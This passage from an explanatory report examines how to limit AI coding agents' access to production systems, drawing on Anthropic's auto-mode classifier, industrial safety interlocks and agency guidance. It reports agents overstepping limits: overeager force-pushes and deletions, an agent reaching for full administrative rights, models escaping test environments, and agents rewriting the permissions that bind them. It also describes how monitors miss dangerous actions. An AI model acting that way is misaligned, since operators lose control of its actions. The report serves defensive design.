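2. It allows tools that can't change anything, such as file reading and search, along with narrow commands that the user has already permitted. It suspends permissions so broad that they would let almost any program run.
3. It allows edits to files inside the project folder, because developers can review these through version control.
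4. It sends the rest to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the contents of CLAUDE.md. The harness removes the agent's explanations so that they can't mislead the classifier. It also removes the results of earlier tool calls, where an attacker might have planted instructions. A separate check scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look suspicious.

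Of the combinations Anthropic tried, a classifier that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly requested. This result supports the argument about customer 4117, because a reviewer that doesn't know the request can't tell a wanted deletion from an unwanted one.

The review has two stages. A fast filter first decides whether to flag the action, and it is biased towards blocking. If it flags the action, the classifier reviews the same material again with longer reasoning. More than twenty default rules cover actions such as destroying or leaking data, switching off logs, changing the agent's own permission settings, searching for usable credentials, and deploying to production. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness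 asks a person, or ends the run if nobody is available.

A user can override some of these rules by asking for the specific action. According to Anthropic, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code, but "force-push this branch" does. Other rules, called hard denies, apply whatever the user says. The defaults can change between versions. Anthropic first listed pushing code directly to the main branch as a blocked action, but its current documentation says such pushes are allowed by default, subject to a check of their content. A company whose pipeline installs whatever reaches the main branch would do well to require a person to approve these pushes.

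### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic published these error rates for an early version:

| Actions tested | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

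The slower stage makes auto mode tolerable by removing nearly all the false alarms, but it also lets more of the dangerous actions through. The 17 per cent figure comes from only 52 actions, so a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 9 to 30 per cent.

The classifier is meant to work out what the user authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) as permission for a force-push. Anthropic said it had found no change to the classifier's instructions that fixed this without unacceptable drawbacks.

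Later results look better. Anthropic ran auto mode on the dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers, and it blocked 937 of 1,053, or 89 per cent. These commands were meant to be obviously dangerous, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier miss rate. The testers caught only six of the commands that auto mode allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 and let 110 through. Adding human review to auto mode would therefore have made almost no difference, at least with inattentive reviewers.

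Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, as severe as deleting production data, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions. A model graded the sessions. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

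In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even with permission checks switched off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09 per cent. Most of the resistance in that test evidently came from the models, so it provides little evidence of what the classifier contributed.

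Auto mode also undermines part of Wang and colleagues' argument. They found no commercial system that used a model to compare actions with the user's intent, and took this as a sign that companies had learned to rely on people. Auto mode does make that comparison, and Anthropic now uses it by default. Their objection that an attacker could deceive the reviewing model as well as the agent still partly holds, though auto mode makes this harder by withholding tool results from the classifier.

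### When the request itself is the problem

The classifier does less to protect users from their own mistaken requests. *Ajar* (2026), which independently tested several agent defences, found that auto mode allowed every tested call when the user's message contained the instruction to make it. Anthropic largely intended this, since a specific request overrides most of the default rules. As a result, if an employee asks the agent to delete the wrong table, the classifier may treat the deletion as authorised.

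Users may also not know everything a command does. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two tasks in which the agent ran exactly the command the user had requested, and auto mode allowed it. In one, a command for updating a database also removed three tables. The user had authorised the command but presumably had not meant to remove the tables.

*Shall We Approve?* proposes running the command in a sandbox first and giving the approver a short report of its actual effects. The median report was under one kilobyte, and the sandbox added about half a second to each allowed command. In the database case, the report gave the approver enough evidence to block the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the script that the task required. Two selected cases can't show how often such surprises occur. A company would also need a realistic copy of its production data for the trial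 run to reveal the same effects.

A similar report would help a human approver. If the booking company's prompt showed "this will delete 41,000 bookings, including 312 for next month", an employee could spot an error that isn't visible in the command alone.

### Which decisions to leave to judgement

Judgement is most useful when an agent needs a permission for its work, but whether it is using that permission properly can only be judged from the task. Examples include clearing old records and choosing between similarly named jobs. Anthropic describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Auto mode blocked the attempt because the role didn't match the request. If the credential could grant either role, an ordinary permission check would have allowed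 the mistake.

Judgement can't guarantee a limit that must hold every time. If a reviewer misses a dangerous action with probability m, and misses are independent, the chance that at least one of n such actions gets through is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ.

If m is 17 per cent, the chance of at least one miss in ten dangerous actions is about 84 per cent, assuming misses are independent. Real misses are unlikely to be independent, and an agent may never attempt ten such actions, but the risk still grows with use. A database role without the right to delete blocks the tenth attempt to delete as reliably as the first.

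Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Its experiment suggests that they will review them badly if approval prompts come every few minutes. The booking company would therefore have to keep prompts rare, perhaps by asking only about production deletions and changes to the database's structure. Each prompt would also have to show the likely effects of the change. A freeze, a ban on deleting recent backups and a ban on changing the agent's own role can be applied without interpreting the task, so the company should enforce them through permissions even if it also writes them into the agent's instructions.

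## The view that permissions need independent layers behind them

A ban on deleting recent backups is itself a setting, so the maintenance agent might change it through the repository, or an administrator might misconfigure it, as Amazon said happened with Kiro's role. People who hold this view expect the permission system to fail at some point and want an independent safeguard to limit the damage when it does.

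The argument for independent layers comes from safety engineering. If a machine or program can change the control that restrains it, the fault that makes it dangerous may also disable the control. Such a control can still be useful, but it shouldn't be the only one.

### The Therac-25 accidents

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Its predecessors, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, had computers only for convenience. Their hardware could run without a computer and had its own interlocks, which block a dangerous action unless a specified condition is met. For the Therac-25, AECL relied more on software for these checks and left out some of the hardware interlocks.

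In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' records. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 gave six people massive radiation overdoses, and some of them died. A 1983 safety analysis by its manufacturer, AECL, assumed that testing had reduced programming errors and apparently left out any that remained. The analysis put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ and gave no justification for the figure.

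That confidence continued after the first injuries. When a patient in Georgia said that the machine had burned her, the technician told her it was impossible. AECL's engineers then told the hospital's physicist that the fault he suspected could not occur. In November 1985, after a second overdose, a Canadian regulator asked AECL for more hardware interlocks. Four more overdoses followed before AECL announced its changes in February 1987, including a circuit that stops the beam after one pulse if it detects an unsafe level of radiation. The circuit protects against a wide range of software errors and hardware failures, as Leveson and Turner explain, even if nobody has found the error.

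The best evidence for independent layers comes from two radiation therapy machines. Leveson and Turner link a software error in the Therac-25 to two overdoses in Tyler, Texas. The older Therac-20 had the same error, but its hardware interlocks kept the error from injuring anyone. This wasn't a controlled comparison, since the machines differed in other ways, and Leveson and Turner warn against attributing an accident to a single cause. But the same error is rarely seen both with and without a separate safeguard.

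The interlocks also hid the error in the Therac-20, which nobody recognised until after the accidents on the newer machine. A company that adds layers behind its agent should therefore investigate whenever one of them is triggered. For example, if the production database rejects a credential meant for staging, the layer has worked, but something else has already gone wrong.

AECL's repairs to individual faults didn't make the machine safe, and Leveson and Turner concluded that with complex software "there will always be another bug". Leveson (2017) reported in *The Therac-25* that engineers were still replacing hardware backups with software, and that software often controlled the backups that remained. The maintenance agent adds a further problem because it could merge a change to its own permissions. The Therac-25's program contained both the faults and the checks, but it couldn't rewrite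 the checks.

### Why a chemical plant has two control systems

Refineries and chemical plants normally separate the ordinary control system, which adjusts valves, temperatures and flows, from a safety instrumented system. The safety system detects dangerous conditions and brings the process to a safe state, for instance by closing a fuel valve when the pressure gets too high. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003) sets out requirements for safety instrumented systems. iTeh Standards' *IEC 61511-1:2016* lists a later edition, but the provisions below are from the 2003 text.

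Unless the ordinary control system also meets the standard, it must be separate and independent enough not to compromise the safety system. IEC defines adequate independence to mean that neither a failure of an ordinary function nor programming access to the ordinary software can cause a dangerous failure of a safety function.

The condition on programming access is the more useful one for agents. In a plant, an engineer who can rewrite the temperature control program must not be able to use that access to disable the emergency shutdown. At the booking company, the agent has good reason to edit code in the repository, but that access also lets it change permissions. The company would fail to meet the condition even if every permission were currently correct.

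IEC also limits how much credit designers can give the ordinary control system for preventing accidents. Unless they build it to the standard, they must assume it reduces risk by a factor of less than ten, and they should remember that it may itself cause the dangerous event. The booking company has a similar reason not to rely heavily on the agent's caution, because the harmful command would probably come from the agent.

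If safety and ordinary functions share hardware or software, everything that could impair the safety function counts as part of the safety system and must meet its requirements. This matches Anderson's rule, and at the booking company both the repository and the pipeline would count as safety equipment.

Separation also lets engineers make routine changes without affecting the safety functions. According to The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017), engineers change ordinary control systems far more often than safety systems. The booking company might release fixes every week, but it will rarely need to change its ban on deleting recent backups, so it has little reason to keep the ban in the same place as the code it is fixing.

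### The Triton attack and the key switch

In 2017, attackers put malicious software known as Triton or Trisis on the safety system of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the attack to a Russian government research institute and describes how the attackers moved through the plant's other networks to reach the safety system.

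The US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises an indictment of one of the institute's employees. The indictment alleges that the attackers wanted to make the plant run unsafely while it appeared to run normally. Instead, their software caused a fault that led the safety system to shut the plant down twice. The shutdown described by the FBI led investigators to the attack.

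The safety controllers had a physical key switch that blocked changes to their programs in the "run" position and allowed them in the "program" position. The industrial security company Dragos reported that the key had been in the program position during normal operation, and judged in *TRISIS Malware* (2017) that the run position would have made tampering much less likely.

Nobody can turn a physical key over a network, so an attacker who had taken over the plant's computers would still have needed someone at the controller to turn it. But the key helped only if the plant returned it to "run" after maintenance, and even then it blocked only the loading of new programs. Once the attackers' additions were in place, they worked whatever the key's position, according to *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

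The controller had another safeguard that turned out to be less relevant. According to Dragos, three processors run the same program and vote on the result, and the controller removes any processor that disagrees with the other two. This protects against a random fault in one processor but not against a bad program, because all three run it.

The FBI recommends that plants control changes to the key's position, audit the keys, and show operators an alarm whenever a controller is in program mode. It also recommends an isolated network for safety systems. Dragos explains that many plants use a shared network anyway because it saves money and gives operators useful data from the safety sensors. Engineers at a software company will feel similar pressure to relax a control during an urgent repair, and may forget to restore it. An alert that repeats until someone restores the control would serve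 the same purpose as the program-mode alarm.

### Layers behind a maintenance agent

Anthropic distinguishes between supervising what an agent does and containing what it can do. Two academic surveys from 2026 recommend combining defences. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* calls for mechanisms that work at different stages, and *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* calls for independent controls that cover one another's failures.

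This is sensible advice, but it's a design principle rather than a measured result. Controls can also complement each other without being independent. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* includes filtered tool output, sandboxed tools, action logs and human review of irreversible actions in its minimum set of controls. A company could put nearly all of these in one harness under one administrator, where a single mistake might disable most of them.

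The booking company could start by moving production into its own cloud account. A credential for the staging account would then have no rights in production unless an administrator deliberately connected the two. The backups could go in a third account. But all three would still belong to one organisation at one provider, and the organisation's top administrator could normally change any of them.

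The agent would still need a credential for legitimate production work. A separate service could keep the long-lived credential and issue the agent a token that expires after, for example, half an hour. Anthropic describes another arrangement, also found in Millstone and colleagues' design, in which a proxy holds the key. The agent can't save a copy of the key, but it can still send a harmful request through the proxy.

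An operating-system sandbox limits the files, processes and networks a program on the host machine can reach. Linux can give a program its own restricted view of these resources, but the program still uses the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. A flaw in that kernel could expose the host. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware, but it still shares the physical machine and the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. It also shares any folders or credentials an administrator makes available inside it.

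Anthropic rates the isolation of its sandbox runtime as good, with very low overhead, and that of a correctly configured virtual machine as excellent, with high overhead. These are a developer's ratings, not test results. Protection also depends on how much of the agent is inside the boundary. Claude Code's built-in sandbox governs only shell commands, but Anthropic explains that running the whole program in a container or virtual machine also restricts its file tools and its connections to outside services. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) restates Anderson's second condition in general terms, saying that a sandbox gives complete protection only if every relevant effect passes through it.

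A network gateway with an allowlist lets the agent connect only to listed addresses. The company could list the production database and leave out unfamiliar websites. The control plane is harder to restrict, because the agent needs to read settings there to diagnose faults. If the provider uses the same address for reading and changing settings, a gateway that checks only addresses can't allow reads but block changes.

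When an action needs approval, the credential service could wait for an employee to confirm it in an app the agent can't access, so that a fault in the harness couldn't produce the approval. The app shouldn't rely on the agent's summary of the action, which could repeat the agent's mistake. Similarly, the IEC requires a plant's alarm to be independent of the ordinary control system if safety after a dangerous fault depends on an operator responding to that alarm.

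The booking company also needs a way to stop the agent without its cooperation. An employee could use a separate account to withdraw the agent's database rights and shut down its machine. IEC normally requires a manual stop that works without the safety system's own controller. A plant that has entered a safe state normally stays there until someone resets it, and the company should likewise prevent the agent from restarting itself through the pipeline.

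Stopping can also cause harm, though. A halt halfway through a series of database changes could leave the booking service unable to run. IEC requires designers to define a safe state for each safety function, and the company would have to do the same. For example, if its database supports transactions for these changes, the company could group them into one, which the database either completes or undoes as a whole.

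| Layer | What it stops at the booking company | What it does not stop | What it shares with other layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate production account | A staging clean-up that tries to use its staging credential in production | Harmful commands from a role that has production rights; harmful releases through the pipeline | The cloud provider and the organisation's top administrator |
| Credential service | Production work outside an issued token's time and scope | Deleting the wrong bookings while the token is valid | The administrator, and the sign-in system used for approvals |
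| Operating-system sandbox | Reading other credentials on the host or editing files outside the permitted folders | Bad commands sent over a permitted database connection | The host's kernel and administrator |
| Virtual machine | The same, with better protection if the agent's kernel has a flaw | Bad commands sent over a permitted database connection | The hypervisor, the physical machine and anything passed in from the host |
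| Gateway with an allowlist | Sending customer data to an unlisted website | Wrong deletions in a listed database; leaks through a listed service | The provider's network settings, if the gateway runs in the same cloud |
| Separate approval channel | The agent approving its own request | An employee approving without reading | Employee sign-in, and the agent's summary if the app relies on it |
| External stop mechanism | Further actions after someone or something detects a problem | Damage the agent has already done | The control plane and whoever administers it |

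Only the approval channel checks whether the agent has chosen the right bookings to delete, and it depends on an employee paying attention. The other layers limit how far a mistake can spread, how long the agent can continue, or what else it can reach.

The problem shown in the last column is bigger for a small company, where one employee may administer every layer, possibly with one login. Anyone who obtained that login could disable all seven layers, so they would provide much less protection than seven layers administered independently.

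### What US agencies recommend

On 16 October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for dealing with agents that exceed their limits. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for advanced AI. The document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but the agencies say the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents.

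Several of the first practice's ten technical controls match the layers above. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend least privilege, a strict network allowlist where possible, and a monitored gateway for any network access the agent needs. They also advise organisations to discard infrastructure after one use where they can, and to limit communication between agents to intended channels. Finally, they advise looking for ways an agent could persist or communicate without authorisation, especially by copying a model's weights or running a model unmonitored.

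The agencies want written instructions that define the task and its limits, as well as a control policy that is enforced automatically. Organisations should be able to block, contain or terminate an agent quickly. Before using their controls, they should test them with people and AI systems.

The remaining control is to design security on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. This directly challenges the view that permissions are enough, because it means an agent is likely to find an undiscovered error in a role. But the assumption is about very capable agents. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the guidance followed a summer in which several companies' models escaped test environments and broke into real organisations. The guidance is weaker evidence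 of how often a maintenance agent would find and exploit such flaws during routine work.

None of the ten technical controls requires different layers to have different administrators or credentials. The agencies' advice on monitoring comes closer to requiring independence. According to a summary in the National Law Review, agents should be unable to access or interfere with monitoring processes and logs. Before restarting an agent after an incident, an organisation should verify that its monitors, shutdown mechanisms and permission restrictions work. It should also check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did.

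Johnson interprets the guidance as a warning against relying only on AI systems to monitor and restrain other AI systems. The passage he quotes covers only who should test the controls, but his concern is still reasonable. He reports that Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation organisation METR, told Congress that leading companies rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor their models during testing, because of the volume of data. If the monitor is a copy of the model it monitors, it might well make the same mistakes.

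### Whether software can back up software

One objection is that a cloud company has no equivalent of the Therac-20's hardware interlocks. A separate account is an entry in the provider's records, and the hypervisor, the gateway and the credential service are all software. Even the stop mechanism sends its instructions to a control plane. If the lesson of the Therac-25 is that hardware must back up software, the booking company can't follow it.

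The reply is that the interlocks helped because they didn't depend on the faulty program, and a second program can be independent of it too. The IEC's definition of adequate independence refers to failures and programming access, and doesn't require the safety function to be in hardware. Leveson and Turner also accepted that designers can build protection against software errors into software. Hardware isn't sufficient either, as the key switch at the petrochemical plant showed.

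Industrial practice partly supports this reply. The 61508 Association describes a range of designs, from physically separate systems to a single controller that runs both ordinary control and safety functions. Manufacturers of the more integrated designs use different hardware or software for the two functions, separate them logically, and obtain third-party certification. But designs that share a controller were still rare in 2017, and the association warned that they might need significant extra technical and organisational measures. Control Engineering's *Separating process control and safety systems* notes that engineers still discuss how much separation plants need.

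So software can provide an independent layer, but someone has to show that it is independent. When the layers are two boxes on separate networks, much of this is visible. In a cloud account, two services may look separate but take their settings from the same file. The booking company has no outside certifier to check this, but it can list, for each layer, which logins can change it, where its settings are stored, and which other services it depends on. If two layers share a login or a settings file, the company should count them as one.

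Several of this company's layers probably depend on the same repository. The company could move the permission files and gateway rules to a repository that the agent can't write to, and have someone other than the usual administrator control the stop mechanism. Every layer would still depend on the cloud provider. That is probably an acceptable risk for a company of twenty people, since its agent is much more likely to come across an overly broad permission than a flaw in the provider's identity system.

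## The view that agents should not hold standing write access to production

Even with all those layers, the maintenance agent would still have a role that can delete production bookings. People who hold this view would remove that role. The agent would then either prepare changes for something else to apply, or receive permission for one task and lose it when the task ends.

### Why a missing right is a strong limit

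If the agent's role lacks delete permission, the database rejects every delete command, whatever the agent's reason for sending it. It also rejects delete commands from anyone who steals the agent's credential. This protection doesn't depend on anyone writing a subtle rule or reading an approval prompt carefully.

Withdrawing a right between tasks gives part of the same protection. If the agent needs to change production for two half-hour jobs a week, a standing credential is usable for 168 hours and a temporary one for a single hour. But that comparison flatters the temporary credential, because many mistakes happen during the job. Let λ be the hourly rate of harm that could occur at any time, T the hours per week that the agent holds the right, n the number of jobs, and q the chance that a job itself goes wrong. The expected number of harmful events in a week is then roughly

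λT + nq.

A time limit reduces T, which helps against stolen credentials and unrequested repairs. To reduce q, somebody or something has to check the change.

Supporters of this view also argue that most useful work doesn't need write access to production. An agent can read logs, find a fault, write a repair and test it on staging. Programmers already submit most changes as pull requests, including changes to infrastructure as code, the files from which software builds servers and databases. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examines 349,975 such pull requests, from people and agents, across 49,241 repositories.

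Most pull requests that agents create do not change infrastructure. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) classified 21,855 merged pull requests that agents had created for open-source projects in June and July 2025. About 63 per cent changed application code but not infrastructure, and another 25 per cent changed only things such as documentation and tests. Fewer than 9 per cent changed infrastructure. However, datasets of pull requests can't show how much other work could be done through pull requests. Clearing old bookings, for example, changes data, so someone would have to write it as a script before anyone could review it.

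### What six cyber agencies recommend

Six agencies wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC and partners, 2026), which CISA announced on 1 May 2026: CISA, the NSA, the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC), and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to grant them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. The booking company's agent conflicts with both recommendations, since it can read, change and delete every customer's booking.

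The agencies also want systems to check an agent's rights at each invocation, because a system that checks only at start-up may keep acting on a permission that no longer holds. In one of their invented scenarios, a customer-support agent receives broad access when it starts, and an attacker later takes over a scheduling component that it uses. The agent continues to rely on stored authorisation decisions, so the attacker reaches account functions that should have required a new check for every request. Anderson's condition that every access must go through the monitor also requires a new check for each command, rather than reliance on a stored decision.

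Their recommendations on privilege and isolation cover the whole life of an agent:

| Stage | Privilege | Isolation and containment |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Give each agent its own cryptographic identity and the minimum rights for its approved tasks; refuse any agent or key missing from a trusted registry | Use separate agents for different functions, with strict controls on what passes between them |
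| Development | Prohibit agents from changing their own privileges, or from passing on rights without an expiry time and a record; restrict permissions automatically after unexpected behaviour | Test in a sandbox before production; build in mechanisms that limit how far a failure spreads |
| Deployment | Begin with little access, extend it as evaluations justify, and withdraw it after failures | Divide systems into segments; put high-risk agents in separate domains; give agents no write access to logs |
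| Operation | Issue temporary credentials for high-impact actions; require fresh proof of identity before every privileged call; check each request at a central point | Hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it |

An appendix lists prerequisites for using agents at all. Organisations should replace long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job ends, and limit rights to the exact resources, operations and times needed. If a sub-task requires extra rights, they should withdraw those rights as soon as the sub-task is finished. In the main text, the agencies say that system designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need human approval.

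Some of this advice is hard to reconcile with the limit to low-risk tasks, since temporary credentials for high-impact actions would be pointless if agents never took any. The agencies probably don't expect every organisation to stay within that limit, and their detailed advice is more a case against standing access than a ban on write access.

ASD's ACSC and its partners support the advice with scenarios and expert judgement, but don't measure how much harm it prevents. They recommend putting reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until practices and standards mature. That priority is easier to accept for a power grid than for a booking service, which loses customers when a repair is late.

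### A migration submitted as a change

The booking company stores the number of guests in each booking as free text and wants to store it as a number. The migration adds a numeric column, copies the values into it, and deletes the old column. With its current permissions, the agent could run all three steps in production itself.

If it could only propose changes, the work would go like this:

1. The agent writes the migration as a script and runs it on staging.
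2. It opens a pull request containing the script and the staging results.
3. An employee reads the request, then approves it or sends it back.
4. The pipeline runs the approved script in production under its own identity.
5. The agent reads the log and proposes a correction if anything failed.

The agent never has a credential that can change the production database. The agent must also lose its permission to merge, or it could skip the third step.

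Staging might not reveal every problem, because its made-up bookings all contain plain numbers, while some real customers have typed "4 or 5". An employee who deals with real bookings might think of that, and so might an agent that can still read the production table. If neither does, the copying step could fail or lose information, even though a person approved the script.

GitHub built its Agentic Workflows product on this separation. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes how the product keeps credentials in separate containers, out of the agent's reach. The agent can read the repository but can only stage changes to it. After the agent exits, fixed checks discard types of change that the workflow's author hasn't allowed, cap the number of changes (for example, at three pull requests per run), and remove secrets and unwanted content. Separate jobs with write permission then make the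 changes that pass. According to GitHub, even a fully compromised agent can't modify the repository directly.

GitHub is describing its own design and gives no test results. It also acknowledges that the design makes agents less useful, since coding agents need broad access to compilers, scripts and other tools. The checks cover the type, number and content of changes, so they could easily pass a well-formed migration that mishandles "4 or 5".

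### The same migration with a right that expires

The alternative to standing access is just-in-time access. *What is just-in-time access?* (Badman and Kosinski, 2026) defines it as giving a person or software permission for specific resources only when needed and for a limited time, then withdrawing it automatically when the task is done.

For the migration, the agent would request permission to change the bookings table and attach its script. An employee would approve access for thirty minutes. The credential service would issue a token for a role that can only alter and update that table. The agent would run the migration, and the service would withdraw the permission when the migration finished or the time ran out.

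If "4 or 5" stops the copying step, the agent can now inspect those rows, decide how to convert them and carry on, whereas the first arrangement would need another pull request. But the employee has approved only a table and a period, and the token permits any command on that table during that period, so the agent could delete the old column before it had copied everything.

An approval that grants access indefinitely only defers the problem of standing access, as the security company CrowdStrike points out. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, suggests limiting access to 30 to 60 minutes for routine administrative changes and a few hours for maintenance windows, and would apply the same model to AI agents. Limits chosen for people may be too long for software, which can send thousands of commands in half an hour. But if the limit is very short, access might expire halfway through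 a migration.

Access may also continue after the token expires, because some databases check a login credential only when a connection opens. A connection made in the twenty-ninth minute can therefore outlast the token. The company would also have to close the connection or remove the role's rights. Otherwise the agent could keep using an old decision, as the agencies' customer-support agent did.

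### Where a wrong action can injure people

The case against direct control is strongest for operational technology, the programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as those at dams and water treatment plants. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025), written with eight other agencies, advises that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there. The agencies reason that AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions independently and can give operators plausible but false information.

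The agencies allow for AI in such plants, and give the example of a maintenance system that reads equipment data and recommends when to take a machine out of service. Engineers put its recommendations through the plant's existing change-approval procedure. The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI system, so that the system needs no persistent access to the plant's network. They also advise limiting active control by AI without a person involved, since problems can escalate before operators notice them.

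The same arrangement works for a booking database. The agent receives exported data and returns a recommendation, so it needs no access to the live system. The advice on safety decisions doesn't apply directly, because a booking database can't injure anyone in the way a dam can.

### Urgent repairs

The most practical objection is that in an emergency, such as the booking service failing at three in the morning, a pull request has to wait for someone to wake up. Soualhi and Suleiman give some idea of how long review can take. For agents' pull requests that changed both application code and infrastructure and drew a response from another person, the median time to merge was 49.8 hours in one dataset and 15.6 hours in another.

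Those times come from open-source projects and include all the waiting, so a company with an employee on call could be much faster. The agent could diagnose the fault and prepare a repair before the employee logged on, and temporary write access would let it apply the repair as soon as the employee approved. But the employee has to be able to judge the repair, and CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

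For some faults, even a few minutes' delay matters. The company might reasonably let the agent restart a stuck web server at any time, because a restart can do little damage. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, which allows for such an exception. But permission to restart the server is still a small standing right to change production, so the objection succeeds against an absolute ban. It is a much weaker reason for giving the agent standing permission to delete bookings.

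### The reviewers' time

Every proposal also needs a reviewer, and reviewers tire just as people answering approval prompts do. Of the agents' pull requests that combined application and infrastructure changes, 43.1 per cent in one dataset and 56.2 per cent in the other were merged with no comment or formal review from anyone but the author. Half of these merged within about half an hour. Among contributors without write access to the repository, 63.6 per cent of agents' pull requests of all kinds received outside review, compared with 82.7 per cent of people's.

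Soualhi and Suleiman describe the silent merges as uninspected, which is too strong, because a maintainer who read a change and merged it without comment would also count as silent. The 56.2 per cent figure comes from only 80 pull requests, and the data predates current models by more than a year. Including infrastructure made review more common in one dataset and apparently less common in the other, so the results don't establish that reviewers neglect infrastructure in particular. But they do make it unsafe to assume that a second person has read a change just because it arrived as a pull request.

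MeriTalk (2026) reports that two US officials disagreed at a Washington conference on 21 October about how much human attention is realistic. Ajay Phogat, an adviser to the chief information officer of Customs and Border Protection, said the "human has always to be in the loop". Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, questioned whether agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He would have tools do the work and report back, under restricted privileges and continuous monitoring.

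Rojas said he wouldn't want to give an agent his own privileges or roles, so he was not arguing for wider access. His position is compatible with temporary rights but hard to reconcile with having a person read every proposal. Phogat's position requires enough people to do that reading. Neither official offered figures on errors or workload. A company of twenty people is probably closer to Rojas's situation, and would do better to reserve its reviewers for the changes that could do the most damage.

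### When the pipeline applies everything

If nobody reviews a proposal and the pipeline applies it anyway, the agent has write access in all but name. Let H be the set of changes that the agent can make with its own credentials, and P the set that the pipeline will make at the agent's request without an independent decision. The agent's effective write access is

H ∪ P.

Taking away the production role removes those changes from H but leaves P unchanged. At the booking company, the agent can merge its own changes and start a deployment, so P includes nearly everything the pipeline can do.

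Commercial products leave this choice to the customer. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* explains that Agentic Workflows can merge pull requests automatically, and that the configuration and applicable policies determine whether anyone must review them. An agent with no write permission of its own could therefore still change the main branch without a person seeing the change.

A pipeline that applies some changes automatically can still give an agent much less access than a credential would. The booking company could let its pipeline add the numeric column and copy the guest numbers without review, because both steps leave the old values in place. An employee would still have to review the deletion of the old column. Reviewers would then see fewer requests, all of them worth their attention.

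That depends on the agent being unable to rewrite the pipeline's rules. Soualhi and Suleiman point out that a passing result gives no independent assurance when a pull request alters the tests meant to check it. They recommend switching off automatic merging for changes to deployment files and requiring approval from someone other than the author.

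## Whether the agent can reach the controls that limit it

A rule can't reliably limit an agent that can rewrite it. Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof covers the obvious case, where an agent edits its own permissions. The maintenance agent can't edit its permissions directly, but it can merge code that the pipeline runs, and the pipeline may be able to edit them.

### The separation condition

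Let R be the set of things the agent can change, directly or through other systems, without anyone else making an independent decision. Let E be the set of things that enforcement relies on. Permissions can be relied on only if

R ∩ E = ∅.

The symbol ∩ picks out whatever the two sets have in common, and ∅ is the empty set, so nothing may belong to both.

R is the set of everything the agent can change, directly or indirectly. It starts with everything the agent's own credentials let it change, plus whatever it could change with any other credential it can read. If anything in R controls what a program does, everything that program can change is added to R. This process repeats until a round adds nothing new.

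E includes the role policies, the boundaries, the program that makes the check, and the login of anyone who can edit these. It also includes any records the program uses for the check, such as the "keep" labels on the booking company's backups.

An agent may propose a change to something in E if somebody else really decides whether to accept it, as with Progent's approval of expansions. If approval is automatic, the change belongs in R.

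If an agent can reach the controls that limit it, the list of its permissions no longer shows what it can do. Keeping those controls out of its reach doesn't make it safe, though, because it can still misuse the permissions it has.

### Whether a right can ever leak

Saltzer and Schroeder asked about O'Hara, who might be able to change who can set a file's permissions. Their question raises the problem of finding R by hand. A year later, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman asked in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) whether a program could always find the answer.

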